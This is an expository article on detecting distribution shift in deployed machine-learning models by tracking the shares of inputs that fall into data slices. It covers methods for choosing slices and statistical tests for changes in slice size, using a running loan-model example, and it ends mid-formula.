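# Monitoring Deployed Models by the Sizes of Data Slices

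## Why the sizes of data slices are monitored

A data slice is the set of inputs that satisfy a rule on their features, the recorded properties of each case. Loan applicants aged 18 to 25 with no credit history form a slice, and so do all mammograms from one make of scanner. To monitor a deployed machine-learning model by slice size, the operator measures what share of the incoming data falls into each slice, compares the shares with those from before deployment, and investigates any marked difference. This method is useful mainly because it requires only the inputs, whereas checking the model's predictions directly requires the correct answers, which are often missing.

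Developers test models before release on data with known answers, but the people and conditions in use may differ from those in the test and may keep changing. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) give this as a reason to keep measuring after release. They add that the methods and even the vocabulary for doing so are still immature.

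### Missing labels

In machine learning, a record's label is its correct answer. The simplest way to measure a deployed model's error rate, the share of its predictions that are wrong, is to wait for the labels and compare them with the predictions. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which the Fed and two other US agencies revised in April 2026, describes a similar procedure for banks. It includes comparing model outputs with real-world outcomes as part of sound validation, though the form of the comparison can depend on what data a bank has.

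Labels for loans take a long time to arrive. Brunholm, Højgaard and colleagues (2026) studied borrowers of the Danish lender Nykredit in *A Functional Representation of Credit Behavior for Probability of Default Modeling*. They label a borrower as a defaulter if any of several events occurs within the next twelve months, such as a payment more than 90 days overdue, a bankruptcy or a write-off of the debt. A default can come to light within a few months, but nobody can confirm that a borrower has not defaulted until the year is over. The first labels are therefore all defaults, and an error rate computed from those alone could be badly wrong.

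*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) calls the time between a decision and its label the "blind period". Its length varies by field. Card companies learn which payments were fraudulent after days or weeks, when customers report charges they did not make. Hospitals may wait months or years to learn whether a clinical model's prediction was correct.

Some labels never become available. In *The price of a weak shadow variable*, Bücker (2026) reanalysed the records of a German bank that had received 9,780 applications for consumer credit and accepted 4,000. Of those 4,000 borrowers, 169 defaulted. The bank will never learn which of the other 5,780 applicants would have defaulted. It cannot treat the accepted applicants as representative of the rest, because it had turned down the people it thought most likely to default. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention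 Problems in Social Systems* (2025), researchers who evaluated lending algorithms only on approved applicants systematically misjudged accuracy among all applicants.

Statisticians call these labels selective labels because the decision determines whose outcome is observed. Outside lending, *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives the examples of bail, where a court can observe reoffending before trial only among the defendants it released, and diagnosis, where a final answer exists only for patients a doctor sent for testing.

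Other labels exist only if somebody pays an expert to produce them. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* considers what would happen if British hospitals let software report normal X-rays with no radiologist involved. Without the radiologists' reports, the hospitals would lose their usual way of catching the software's mistakes. Radiologists could still read a random sample of the images, but that would take up some of the time the software was supposed to save.

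*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 academic and industry sources. Fifteen of them report missing or late labels as a difficulty, and eight offer a way to address it, usually a substitute measurement. The review lists the reliability of such substitutes as an open problem.

*Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) reports on seven focus groups with 37 practitioners, many in banking and financial technology. In six of the groups, participants tracked some summary of the model's predictions, such as the share of cases it flagged. In five, they tracked summaries of single features, such as how often a value was missing. Slices defined by a rule on features came up in only one group, which gave the example of "power users" with more than 20 sessions a week. Seven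 groups are too few to estimate how common any practice is, but this evidence suggests that slice-size monitoring is far from standard.

### Slice sizes and a loan model

The rule that defines a slice can be a range of values (income below $30,000), a category (self-employed), or a combination of these. It uses only features, not the label, so an operator can apply it as soon as a record arrives.

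The comparison is between the *baseline data*, which are labelled records from before deployment, and the *deployment data*, which are the inputs the model receives in use, usually without labels. If *n* of a dataset's *N* records satisfy the slice's rule, the *slice size* is the share *n*/*N*, sometimes called the slice's fractional support. Using shares instead of raw counts makes it fair to compare datasets of different sizes, such as 10,000 baseline records and 2,500 records from the past month.

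A small invented example will serve throughout. A lender uses a model to predict whether each applicant would repay a loan, and divides applicants by annual income into three slices. For the baseline data, suppose that the lender has the correct answer for every applicant. (The German bank shows why a real lender would not.)

| Slice | Annual income | Slice size | Error rate | Applicants per 10,000 | Wrong predictions |
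|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | above $60,000 | 70% | 5% | 7,000 | 350 |
| B | $30,000 to $60,000 | 20% | 10% | 2,000 | 200 |
| C | below $30,000 | 10% | 40% | 1,000 | 400 |
| All | | 100% | 9.5% | 10,000 | 950 |

The overall error rate is the average of the error rates in the slices, with each slice weighted by its size:

0.70 × 5% + 0.20 × 10% + 0.10 × 40% = 3.5% + 2% + 4% = 9.5%.

A set of slices is a *partition* if every applicant belongs to exactly one of them, as with A, B and C. Slices need not form a partition. For example, "under 25" and "income below $30,000" overlap, and many applicants belong to neither.

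Slice C holds a tenth of the applicants and about 42% of the errors. It is a *weak slice*, meaning one on which the model's error rate is statistically significantly higher than its overall error rate. B's error rate of 10% is also above the overall rate of 9.5%, but among 2,000 applicants that is only ten extra errors, which chance could easily produce, so B is not a weak slice.

### What can change

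Write *x* for an applicant's features and *y* for the correct answer, here whether the applicant would repay. The data as a whole follow a joint distribution p(x, y), which gives the probability of meeting each combination of features and answer. Ackerman, Barash and colleagues (2022), in *Theory and Practice of Quality Assurance for Machine Learning Systems*, use the standard way of splitting it into two factors:

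p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y given x).

The joint distribution is the product of p(x), how often each kind of applicant appears, and p(y given x), how likely each answer is for that kind of applicant. If the joint distribution in deployment differs from the one in the baseline data, at least one of these factors must have changed.

*Input shift* is a change in p(x) while p(y given x) stays the same. Suppose the lender starts advertising to students. More applicants now earn below $30,000, and slice C grows from 10% to 15% of the total, but a person with a given income and credit history is as likely to repay as before.

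*Concept shift* is a change in p(y given x). Suppose the lender's applicants are the same mix as last year, but rents have risen steeply, and applicants on low incomes now default more often than people with identical application forms did a year ago. The model learned the old pattern, so it will underestimate their risk.

Both can happen together, as they probably would in a recession, which changes who asks for a loan as well as who can pay it back. Input shift is also called covariate shift, data drift or virtual drift, and the 2022 book warns that practitioners disagree on how to define the various terms.

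The distinction matters because slice sizes depend only on the inputs. The expected size of a slice is the sum of p(x) over all inputs that satisfy its rule, which does not involve the label *y*. Slice C grows when the student campaign brings in new applicants, but if rents rise and the applicants stay the same, A, B and C remain at 70%, 20% and 10%, however many loans go bad. Every method that uses inputs alone has this limit. In a table of what an operator can observe without labels, Solozobov answers "yes" for input shift and "no" for concept shift.

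Input shift can be univariate or multivariate. A *univariate change* is a change in the distribution of a single feature. The growth of slice C is an example, and it is visible in a chart of applicants' incomes. A *multivariate change* is a change in the joint distribution of several features, and it can occur while each feature's own distribution stays the same. Suppose that in the baseline data, out of every 1,000 applicants, 100 earn below $30,000, 200 are under 25, and 80 are both. Some months later, the first two counts are the same, but only 20 applicants are both. Low earners used to be mostly under 25 and are now mostly older. Charts of income and age look the same as before, and slice C is still 10% of applicants, but the slice "under 25 *and* below $30,000" has shrunk from 8% to 2%. Whether operators notice such a change therefore depends on which slices they count.

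### Two claims about a changed slice size

Suppose the lender sees slice C grow from 10% to 15%, more than chance would explain. Since C is a range of incomes, applicants' incomes must have changed. People who propose monitoring slice sizes make two further claims, which need to be examined separately.

One reason to monitor slice sizes is that changes in them signal a wider change in the data. On this view, a limited set of slices can act as a sample of the whole input distribution, p(x), so their sizes will change when features or combinations of features shift, including some shifts that charts of individual features would not show. This claim is about p(x) and does not involve labels.

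The other reason is that changed slice sizes signal a change in the model's performance. The lender's model is wrong about 40% of the applicants in C and only 5% of those in A, so the lender would expect more mistakes overall if C grows and A shrinks, and fewer if C shrinks. But mistakes depend on *y*, and the lender is trying to infer this change from data in which *y* is absent.

Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, note that teams without timely labels commonly track shifts in the data instead of performance, although detecting a shift does not establish how it affects the model. Much of monitoring practice nonetheless relies on inferring a change in performance from a change in the data. The shift may not even come from the applicants, since a fault in the software that prepares the features can alter their recorded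 incomes.

*When to Trust a PFN* (2026), a study of general-purpose models for tabular data, describes four datasets, one of them on credit default, in which the data changed plainly but accuracy held up fairly well. Five standard shift detectors all distinguished the new inputs from the old, scoring at least 0.9 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect separation. Yet on all four datasets, the loss of accuracy stayed below the study's threshold for harm, a rather generous 4.8 percentage points or so. On the credit dataset, a loss of that size would raise the error rate from 9.5% to more than 14%, which few lenders would call harmless. Even so, an operator who treated the detectors' high scores as a measure of damage would have been misled.

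Ackerman, Dube and colleagues at IBM tested both claims with a method they proposed in *Machine Learning Model Drift Detection Via Weak Data Slices* (2021). The same five researchers had earlier tried to detect trouble without labels by tracking a model's confidence in its predictions, in *Detection of Data Drift and Outliers Affecting Machine Learning Model Performance* (2020). In the 2021 paper they used the inputs instead. They found a model's weak slices in baseline data with an existing search procedure, then compared the sizes of those slices between the baseline and deployment data. One test checked for a change in the data and another for a likely rise in the error rate. On census records, recordings of frog calls and mammograms, with shifts the researchers had introduced themselves, both tests detected large shifts more often than small ones.

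## How the slices are chosen

An operator can notice a change only in the slices it counts, and counting every possible slice is impractical. The census records in the IBM experiments have 13 features. Cutting each feature into five ranges would give 65 slices on one feature, 1,950 on two and 35,750 on three, and many of the three-feature slices would contain hardly any records.

Some methods pick slices that matter to the business or that contain many of the model's errors. Others divide up the inputs without considering errors. In every case, the operator defines the rules using the baseline data and applies the same rules to the deployment data, because slice sizes are not comparable if the rules differ.

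### Rules written by people

People who know the field can write the rules that define the slices. A lender's credit officers might want to track the self-employed, or applicants from a town where a large employer has just closed. Writing rules by hand takes no labels or special software, and everyone involved can understand the slices. The weak-slice test that Ackerman and colleagues proposed in 2021 works with both handwritten rules and rules from a search program. Practitioners also supply the slices for Mandoline, a method for estimating a model's performance, as Giobergia and de Alfaro note in *Detecting Interpretable Subgroup Drifts* (2024).

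*FreaAI* (Ackerman, Raz and Zalmanovici, 2021) describes a systematic way that software testers write such rules. An analyst divides each attribute into a few named values, such as young, middle-aged and elderly, then forms every combination of one value, two values and so on, up to some limit. The attributes can include information that the model does not use. A combination that matches no baseline records is still useful, because it shows a kind of input on which nobody has tested the model.

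People who choose slices by hand tend to list the problems they already expect. An automated search found a slice that few would think to check, in a model that uses census records to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The model was right about 85% of the time overall, but only about 75% of the time for people aged 33 to 64 who work more than 40 hours a week.

### Weak slices from FreaAI

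The search program was FreaAI, which IBM built to find slices where a model does worse than average. It takes a table of labelled test records with the model's prediction for each one, and does not need access to the model. FreaAI searches single features first, then combinations of two or three.

For a categorical feature, FreaAI computes the model's accuracy on each category. A numeric feature is harder, because a range where the model performs poorly could start and end anywhere. FreaAI uses two heuristics that often find such ranges without trying every range.

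The highest-density heuristic starts with the shortest range that contains a given share of the records, such as 90%. It then shrinks this to the shortest range that contains 85% and compares the model's accuracy on the two. If accuracy falls, the narrower range is a candidate slice. If accuracy rises, the model must be doing worse on at least one of the strips just cut off, so the program examines those. For one feature of the frog recordings, accuracy rose from 98.40% to 98.58% at this step, which indicated lower accuracy in at least one of the strips. The program later drops the densest range and repeats the process on the other records until only about a tenth remain.

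The decision-tree heuristic can handle several features at once. A decision tree is a branching series of yes-or-no questions about a record. For each set of one, two or three features, FreaAI trains a tree to predict whether the original model got a record right or wrong. The tree's own accuracy does not matter. The program searches the branches for groups where the original model is often wrong. The questions that lead to such a group ("Is income below $30,000? Is age under 25?") form a slice rule.

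FreaAI then discards candidates that are too small or too accurate. The minimum number of records in a slice (the minimum support) is 2 or a set percentage of the model's errors in the whole dataset, whichever is larger. The paper gives the percentage as 0.5%, but its results fit 5%, since the model made about 2,170 errors on the census records and the smallest slice there contains 108 people. By default, a slice's accuracy must also be about 4% below the bottom of the confidence interval for the model's overall accuracy. For the census model, this means below roughly 81%.

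The last filter asks whether a slice's poor accuracy could be down to chance. Suppose the test data contain *N* records, of which the model classified *K* correctly, and the slice contains *n* records, of which the model classified *k* correctly. If someone drew *n* records at random from the test data, without putting any back, the number of correct ones, *X*, would follow the hypergeometric distribution:

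P(X = x) = (K choose x) · (N − K choose n − x) / (N choose n).

Here "K choose x" is the number of ways to pick *x* items out of *K*. The top of the fraction counts the draws that contain exactly *x* correct records, and the bottom counts all possible draws. To get the slice's p-value, FreaAI adds up the probabilities of every result at least as bad as the one it observed:

p = P(X = 0) + P(X = 1) + … + P(X = k).

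It keeps the slice if *p* is below 0.05.

Ackerman and colleagues work through an example from a set of German credit records. The model was correct for 230 of 300 applicants, or 76.7%, but for only 14 of the 21 applicants in one category of credit history, or 66.7%. In a random draw of 21 applicants, it would be correct for 16.1 on average. With *N* = 300, *K* = 230, *n* = 21 and *k* = 14, the formula gives *p* ≈ 0.193. Almost one random group in five would do this badly, so FreaAI discards the slice. It would have kept the slice if the model had been correct for 12 or fewer of the 21.

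The invented lender's slice B would not pass, since its *p* is about 0.2. Larger slices pass more easily. With the same accuracy, *p* would be about 0.08 if the slice contained 42 applicants and about 0.01 if it contained 84.

The filter removes few slices when there is a lot of data. It kept 185 of the 639 slices that the decision-tree heuristic proposed on the credit records, but 306 of 321 on the 14,653 census records. The p-values are also too low, because FreaAI searches for slices and tests them on the same records. A search through thousands of groups will find some that have many errors by luck, and the errors that got them selected also make them look significant. The FreaAI paper leaves a correction for this to future work and calls the filter an initial sanity check. An operator with enough labelled data could hold some back and remeasure each slice's error rate on it.

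FreaAI's slices also overlap heavily. In the 2021 experiments, Ackerman and colleagues split each dataset in half and searched one half for weak slices. The searched half of the frog data contained about 20 errors, but FreaAI found an average of 771 weak slices in it, so most of these must be different descriptions of the same few errors. It found 187 in the census records and 29 in the mammograms. In each of the three datasets, the slices together contained 92% to 95% of the errors.

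Slices that cover the model's errors can still leave much of the input unmonitored. The mammogram slices used only about a fifth of the available features, so a change in the others would go unnoticed unless it also affected a feature in a slice. FreaAI also does not search sparse parts of the data. On the census records, the model did badly on people with very large capital losses, but there were too few of them to form a significant slice.

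### Frequent combinations of values

A different approach is to list every combination of values that is common enough to be worth watching. Data-mining researchers call a value such as "sector = private" an item, and a set of items an itemset. Giobergia and de Alfaro use itemsets as slices. One of their examples, women under 36 who work in the private sector, makes up about 10% of the census records.

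The inputs are a minimum slice size and a table of records whose numeric features have been cut into ranges. A standard algorithm called Apriori first counts the records with each single value and drops values that fall below the minimum. It then counts pairs of the remaining values, then triples, and so on. It can skip most combinations because a combination is never more common than its rarest part. If only 3% of applicants are self-employed and the minimum is 5%, the algorithm does not need to count self-employed applicants under 25.

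The output is a complete list of the slices above the minimum size, chosen without using the model's errors. An operator that has labels can add error rates afterwards. *Identifying Biased Subgroups in Ranking and Classification* (2021) defines the "divergence" of an itemset as the average outcome among its records minus the average among all records. The outcome can be whether the model was wrong. The lender's slice C, with an error rate of 40% against 9.5% overall, has a divergence of 30.5 percentage points.

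The lists can be very long. *Divisi* (2025) compares two exhaustive methods with a faster search that uses a sample of the records. Both exhaustive methods became much slower as the minimum size fell, and the itemset method ran out of memory on one of the three datasets. Once the list exists, though, counting takes little computation. Giobergia and de Alfaro work out which records belong to which slices with a single matrix multiplication. In effect, they score each record by the fraction of a slice's conditions it meets, then round the score down. An applicant who is under 25 but earns $50,000 scores 0.5 for "under 25 and below $30,000", which rounds down to 0. Only applicants who meet both conditions score 1.

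The minimum size is more of a problem for monitoring slice sizes than for tracking accuracy as labels arrive, which was Giobergia and de Alfaro's goal. They reasonably leave out groups with almost no baseline records, because nobody can measure the model's accuracy on them. But a lender would want to notice a group that makes up 2% of the baseline data and later grows to 8%, and a minimum of 5% would keep that group off the list.

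### Partitions built from the inputs

The slices described so far can overlap, and some records may belong to none of them. A partition puts every record in exactly one slice, so the slice sizes add up to 100%. A regular grid is a partition, but it has too many cells when there are many features. With ten features and five ranges for each, it would have almost 10 million cells, nearly all of them empty. Several other methods produce far fewer slices without using labels.

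The oldest of these, from 2006, is the kdq-tree, which Dasu, Krishnan and colleagues introduced in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Detecting Changes in Multi-Dimensional Data Streams*. It treats the records as points in a box with equal sides, so an operator would first put the features on the same scale. The algorithm cuts the box in half across the first feature, cuts each half across the second feature, and so on, returning to the first feature after the last. With incomes from $0 to $200,000 and ages from 20 to 80, the first cut would be at $100,000 and the next two at age 50. By default, it stops cutting a box that contains fewer than 100 records or whose sides have all shrunk to about a thousandth of their original length.

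No box has one side more than twice as long as another. But the cuts don't depend on where the records are, so some boxes can be nearly empty while others are close to the limit. The algorithm can also stop before it has used every feature. If 10,000 records are spread evenly, seven rounds of cutting leave about 78 in each box. In a dataset with 20 features, the last 13 would then not affect the slices, so a change in only those features would not change any count.

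*QuantTree* (Boracchi, Carrera and colleagues, 2018) sets the number of records in each slice in advance. Suppose the lender has 10,000 baseline applicants and wants four slices of 25% each. The algorithm randomly picks a feature and one end of its range, say the low end of income. It finds the income that cuts off the lowest 2,500 applicants, perhaps $52,000, and everyone at or below that income forms the first slice. It then picks a feature and an end again, perhaps the high end of age, and the oldest 2,500 of the remaining 7,500 applicants form the second slice. One more cut divides the last 5,000 applicants into the third and fourth slices.

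No slice can start out nearly empty, and fixing the shares has an advantage for testing that the next section explains. However, the slices are arbitrary, and a second run on the same data would probably give different ones. With 32 slices there are only 31 real cuts, so in a dataset with 100 features, at least 69 would not be used. The method also assumes that features vary continuously. If a feature has only two values, such as whether someone owns a home, there may be no way to cut off exactly a quarter of the records. *Change Detection in Multivariate data streams*, by Nogara Notarianni, Leveni and colleagues, uses a later version, Kernel-QuantTree, to monitor data as a continuous stream instead of in separate batches.

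Both of these methods can draw a boundary straight through a natural group of similar records, or put parts of several groups into the same slice. Liu, Lu and Zhang (2020), in *Concept Drift Detection via Equal Intensity k-means Space Partitioning*, object that such slices are hard to explain and can hide changes. They use clusters instead. The standard k-means algorithm assigns each record to the nearest of *K* centres, moves each centre to the average of its records, and repeats until little changes. The clusters can come out very unequal in size, so Liu and colleagues add steps to even them out:

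1. Set *K* to the number of baseline records divided by 50, since they want at least 50 records in every cluster.
2. Find the record that is furthest from its nearest neighbour. Group it with enough of its neighbours to make up one *K*th of the data, take the average of the group as a starting centre, and set the group aside. Repeat until there are *K* centres.
3. Run k-means from these centres.
4. If any cluster has fewer than 50 records, multiply every record's distance to each centre by e^(θ(r − 1)), where *r* is the cluster's share of the data, and reassign the records. With θ = 1, the multiplier is about 0.50 for a cluster with 30% of the data and 0.39 for one with 5%, so large clusters lose borderline records to small ones. Try values of θ from 0 to 1.5.
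5. If no value works, reduce *K* by one and start again from step 2.

Clusters are kept compact because a slice's size does not reflect changes inside it. Suppose everyone in the lender's slice B earned about $35,000 last year and earns about $55,000 this year. All of them are still between $30,000 and $60,000, so B is still 20% of the total. Smaller slices make such hidden changes less likely, but slices that are too small contain too few records to test. With 1,000 baseline records and a minimum of 50 per cluster, there can be at most 20 clusters. Clusters also come with no rule describing their members, so an operator who sees that cluster 7 has grown must look through its records to find out who they are.

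IBM's density-based slices have readable rules. Ackerman, Farchi and colleagues describe them in *Density-based interpretable hypercube region partitioning for mixed numeric and categorical data* (2021). The method aims to separate crowded parts of the data from sparse and empty ones. It first gives each record a density score, such as the distance to its tenth-nearest neighbour, where a short distance means a crowded area. The distance can combine numbers and categories by averaging the differences on each feature. The method then trains a regression tree, a decision tree that predicts a number, to predict the density score from the features. Each branch ends in a slice of fairly uniform density.

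The algorithm also turns large gaps in the data into empty slices. In one example, a feature runs from 187 to 711, and the tree splits it at 567.5. No record has a value between 469 and 666, a gap that covers about 38% of the range. The researchers suggest making any gap longer than 10% of a feature's range into an empty slice. When they applied the method to the ages and weekly working hours of 1,000 people from the census records, they got seven slices with people in them and three empty ones. One of the empty slices was for people in their mid-70s or older who worked more than about 55 hours a week.

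A single extreme record can distort these slices. If the highest income in the data is $200,000 and the lender adds one applicant who earns $1,000,000, about 80% of the income range is empty. The researchers recommend first removing the most isolated records, perhaps 1% of them all, though they acknowledge that this can discard valid records of unusual people.

In their 2022 book, Ackerman and colleagues suggest using these slices for monitoring. They sort incoming records into four categories:

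- records in slices that are not very sparse
- records in very sparse slices
- records in slices that were empty in the baseline data
- records with a value outside the baseline range, such as a higher income than any seen before or a new country of origin

The last two categories contain no baseline records, so any sizeable group there is a sign of something new. Most other methods would put such records into an existing slice, a weakness that a later section discusses. The book reports no experiments on how well the categories work. Some gaps in the baseline data are probably accidents of sampling, and a second sample from the same population would put a few people in them even though nothing had changed. The lender could check for this by setting aside some baseline applicants, building the slices without them, and counting how many fall into the "empty" ones.

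### Clusters of images and text

A rule such as "income below $30,000" makes no sense for an X-ray or a customer's email, because a single pixel or letter means little. Rules can instead use information that accompanies the input. In the mammogram experiment, the slices used facts such as the patient's earlier tests and the make of the imaging machine, which the image model never received. For photographs, Giobergia and de Alfaro suggest the camera, the location, or whether the picture was taken indoors.

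If there is no such information, an operator can use embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that a neural network produces for an input. Similar inputs tend to get similar numbers, so two emails about a lost card should have similar embeddings even if they share few words. Seldon, which makes model-monitoring software, lists pretrained text embeddings and the internal layers of a network among the ways to prepare data for its drift detectors.

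A detector can compare embeddings directly, but an operator can also use them to define slices. The operator computes embeddings for the baseline inputs, groups them with a method such as k-means, and saves the centre of each cluster. It then assigns each new input to the cluster whose centre is nearest to the input's embedding, and calculates the share of inputs in each cluster. If a bank did this with customers' emails, one cluster might contain mostly messages about lost cards, and the bank could track that cluster's share from week to week.

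The slices depend on which embedding model the operator uses. One model might group emails by subject and another by language or length, and either grouping may be unrelated to where the bank's own model makes mistakes. If the operator replaces the embedding model, it must rebuild the clusters and recount the baseline data, or the sizes will not be comparable. Somebody also has to read examples from each cluster to work out what it contains. The FreaAI paper reports a similar difficulty with tabular data. Clustering the test records did reveal clusters where the model performed poorly, but the researchers could not reliably tell which features were responsible.

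### Comparing the choices

| Method | Inputs covered | Overlap | Readability | Link to model errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules written by people | Those people think of | Usually some | High | Through people's judgement |
| FreaAI | Mainly areas with many errors | Heavy | High | Direct |
| Frequent itemsets | Common combinations | Heavy | High, but long lists | Optional |
| kdq-tree | All | None | Moderate | None |
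| QuantTree | All | None | Moderate, but arbitrary | None |
| Equal-intensity k-means | All | None | Low | None |
| Density-based slices | All, including empty areas and new values | None | High with few features | Suggested, untested |
| Embedding clusters | All | None | Low until someone reads examples | None |

"None" in the last column means that the method does not use the model's errors to draw the slices. If the baseline data have labels, the operator can still measure the error rate in each slice afterwards, as the lender did for A, B and C. The advantage of FreaAI is that it uses the errors to draw the boundaries. Suppose the lender's model does badly on low earners under 25 but well on older people with the same income. A QuantTree slice of everyone who earns up to $52,000 would mix the two groups, and its error rate would be only somewhat high. A decision tree trained on the errors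 could separate them.

The better method depends on which of the two claims about slice sizes the operator is relying on. To detect a wider change in the data, the operator needs slices that cover as much of the input as possible, and weak slices can leave large parts out. Ackerman and colleagues see this as less of a drawback for detecting a change in the model's performance, since changes outside the weak slices may have little effect on its errors. Most partitions have the opposite problem, because they give a harmless change in an easy group of applicants as much weight as a change in a group the model often gets wrong.

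The two approaches can be combined. FreaAI's slices sometimes include areas with hardly any records, where mistakes may reflect a lack of data more than a fault in the model. Ackerman and colleagues therefore suggest finding the dense areas first and searching for weak slices only there. An operator could also monitor both a partition and a set of weak slices. This would cover more kinds of change, but each extra slice adds another chance of a false alarm.

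## How a change in slice size is tested

A slice's share of the data varies a little from one batch to the next, even when the lender's applicants as a whole stay the same. A significance test gives a p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. The usual cut-off is 0.05, as in FreaAI's filter.

Suppose the slice of applicants with no credit history contains 500 of the lender's 10,000 baseline applicants, or 5%. In the latest batch of 2,000 applicants, it contains 130, or 6.5%. At the baseline rate, the lender would expect 100, so it needs to test whether chance could explain the extra 30.

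### Testing one slice

Ackerman and colleagues use the standard z-test for a difference between two proportions:

z = (s₂ − s₁) / √[s(1 − s) · (1/N₁ + 1/N₂)].

Here *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the slice sizes in the baseline and deployment data, and *N*₁ and *N*₂ are the numbers of records in each. The *s* without a subscript is the slice's share of both datasets combined, here 630/12,000 = 5.25%. Penn State's *Normal Approximation Method Formulas* explains that the datasets are combined because the test starts by assuming that the true shares are equal (the null hypothesis).

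The bottom of the fraction is the standard error, the typical size of a chance difference. It comes to 0.00546, or about half a percentage point, so

z = 0.015 / 0.00546 ≈ 2.75.

If nothing has changed, *z* approximately follows the standard normal distribution, the bell curve centred on 0. A value at least 2.75 from 0 in either direction would then occur about 6 times in 1,000 (*p* ≈ 0.006). For a single slice, this is good evidence of a change.

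The continuity correction moves the difference towards zero by ½(1/N₁ + 1/N₂) to allow for approximating whole-number counts with a smooth bell curve. In the example, it lowers *z* to 2.69 and raises *p* to 0.007. NCSS's *Two Proportions*, a statistics software manual, cites two statisticians who advise against ever using the equivalent correction to the chi-squared test. Critics usually object that it makes real differences too hard to detect. With thousands of records, whether to apply it rarely matters.

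These p-values are two-sided, so they count both growth and shrinkage. Ackerman and colleagues use the two-sided test to look for any change in the data. They expect weak slices to grow when the model makes more mistakes, so they use a one-sided test, which counts only growth, to look for a likely rise in the error rate. For the slice with no credit history, the one-sided p-value is half as large, about 0.003. If the slice had shrunk, the one-sided test could not have flagged it.

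### Testing many slices

Suppose the lender has 187 slices, as many as FreaAI found in the census records. If it tested each at the 0.05 level, it would expect about nine false alarms in every batch, even if its applicants had not changed. Ackerman and colleagues therefore limit the family-wise error rate, the probability of at least one false alarm across all the tests.

The simplest way is the Bonferroni correction, which divides 0.05 by the number of tests. Holm (1979), in *A Simple Sequentially Rejective Multiple Test Procedure*, improved on it with a method that works as follows for *K* slices and a permitted error rate α:

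1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with α/*K*. If it is larger than that, stop without flagging any slice.
3. Otherwise, flag the slice and compare the next p-value with α/(*K* − 1), the one after that with α/(*K* − 2), and so on.
4. Stop at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold, and leave that slice and all the remaining ones unflagged.

If four slices have p-values of 0.006, 0.013, 0.03 and 0.20, and α = 0.05, their thresholds are 0.0125, 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05. The first two slices are flagged because their p-values are below their thresholds. The third p-value is above its threshold, so the procedure stops there. Bonferroni would compare all four p-values with 0.0125 and flag only the first slice. In an example with ten tests, Holm found that his procedure raised the probability of detecting both of two moderate effects from 0.439 to 0.565.

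Weak slices overlap, so their p-values tend to be correlated. If more applicants have low incomes and no credit history, every slice that includes such people will grow. Holm's proof still holds because it relies only on Boole's inequality, by which the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate probabilities, however the events are related.

Suppose that *m* of the *K* slices have not changed. The chance that any of these has a p-value of α/*m* or less is at most *m* × α/*m* = α. Otherwise, all *m* p-values are above α/*m*. When the procedure reaches the first unchanged slice, it has flagged only changed ones, so at least *m* slices are still unflagged and the threshold is at most α/*m*. The unchanged slice's p-value is above this threshold, so the procedure stops without a false alarm.

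For the lender's 187 slices, the first threshold is 0.05/187 ≈ 0.00027. The slice with no credit history has a p-value of 0.006, more than twenty times the threshold. Its growth would be significant if it were the only slice tested, but it is not unusual for the largest change among 187 slices to be this big.

Ackerman and colleagues raise an alarm if Holm's procedure flags any slice. That depends only on the procedure's first comparison, which is the same as Bonferroni's, so both methods raise an alarm in the same cases. Holm's later steps help identify which other slices have changed.

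Both methods are also stricter than necessary when the slices overlap heavily. If all 187 slices were identical, there would be only one test, and 0.05 would be the right threshold. The lender could find a more suitable threshold by shuffling. It would mix the baseline and deployment records, divide them at random into groups of the original sizes, and note the smallest p-value among the slices. After repeating this a few thousand times, it would set the threshold at the value that only 5% of these smallest p-values fell below. The shuffled groups contain the same overlaps as the real data, so the threshold accounts for them.

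The lender can also give important slices higher thresholds. Holm's paper includes a version in which each test has a weight. If the lender gives the slice with no credit history a weight of 40 and the other 186 slices a weight of 1 each, the important slice's first threshold is 0.05 × 40/226 ≈ 0.009, which is above its p-value of 0.006. The first threshold for each of the others falls slightly, from 0.00027 to 0.00022. The guarantee holds only if the lender chooses the weights before looking at the new data. Ackerman and colleagues planned to try weights based on a slice's size or error rate.

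### Sample size and small slices

A larger batch can also bring the slice's p-value below the threshold. With the same shares of 5% and 6.5%, the p-value would reach 0.00027 in a batch of about 4,400 applicants. But if the true share has risen to exactly 6.5%, the observed share will be lower than that about half the time, and the test would then miss the change. The lender would need about 9,400 applicants to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

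More deployment data cannot make up for a small baseline. The standard error includes 1/*N*₁, which stays the same however many new records arrive. Each half of the mammogram data had 284 records. With a baseline that small and 29 weak slices to test, a slice that started at 5% would have to reach nearly 11% to pass the first threshold, even with unlimited new mammograms.

Small slices must grow by a larger proportion than big ones before the test can detect the growth. The next table gives the smallest share that would count as significant growth in a batch of 2,000, with 10,000 baseline records and the two-sided test without the continuity correction.

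| Share in baseline | Expected records in batch | Share needed, one slice tested | Share needed, 187 slices tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 10 | 0.86% | 1.20% |
| 5% | 100 | 6.1% | 7.0% |
| 50% | 1,000 | 52.4% | 54.5% |

The smallest slice would have to more than double to stand out among 187, whereas the largest would need to grow by only 9%.

The first row is still optimistic, because the bell curve approximates very small probabilities poorly when counts are low. Suppose a slice grows from 50 of 10,000 records to 24 of 2,000. The plain z-test gives *p* ≈ 0.00026, just low enough to pass. With the continuity correction, *p* is about 0.0005. Fisher's exact test, which uses the same hypergeometric distribution as FreaAI's filter, gives about 0.0008. Fisher's test is conservative, and the two statisticians whom NCSS cites reject both it and the continuity correction. But the plain test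 is too lenient for a slice with a few dozen records and a threshold this low, so an operator should not rely on it there.

### Testing a whole partition

If the slices form a partition, the operator can test all their sizes at once with Pearson's chi-squared test, which dates from 1900. For each slice, the operator works out how many baseline and deployment records it would contain if its share of both datasets were the same. With *O* for an observed count and *E* for the expected one, the test statistic is

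χ² = sum of (O − E)²/E,

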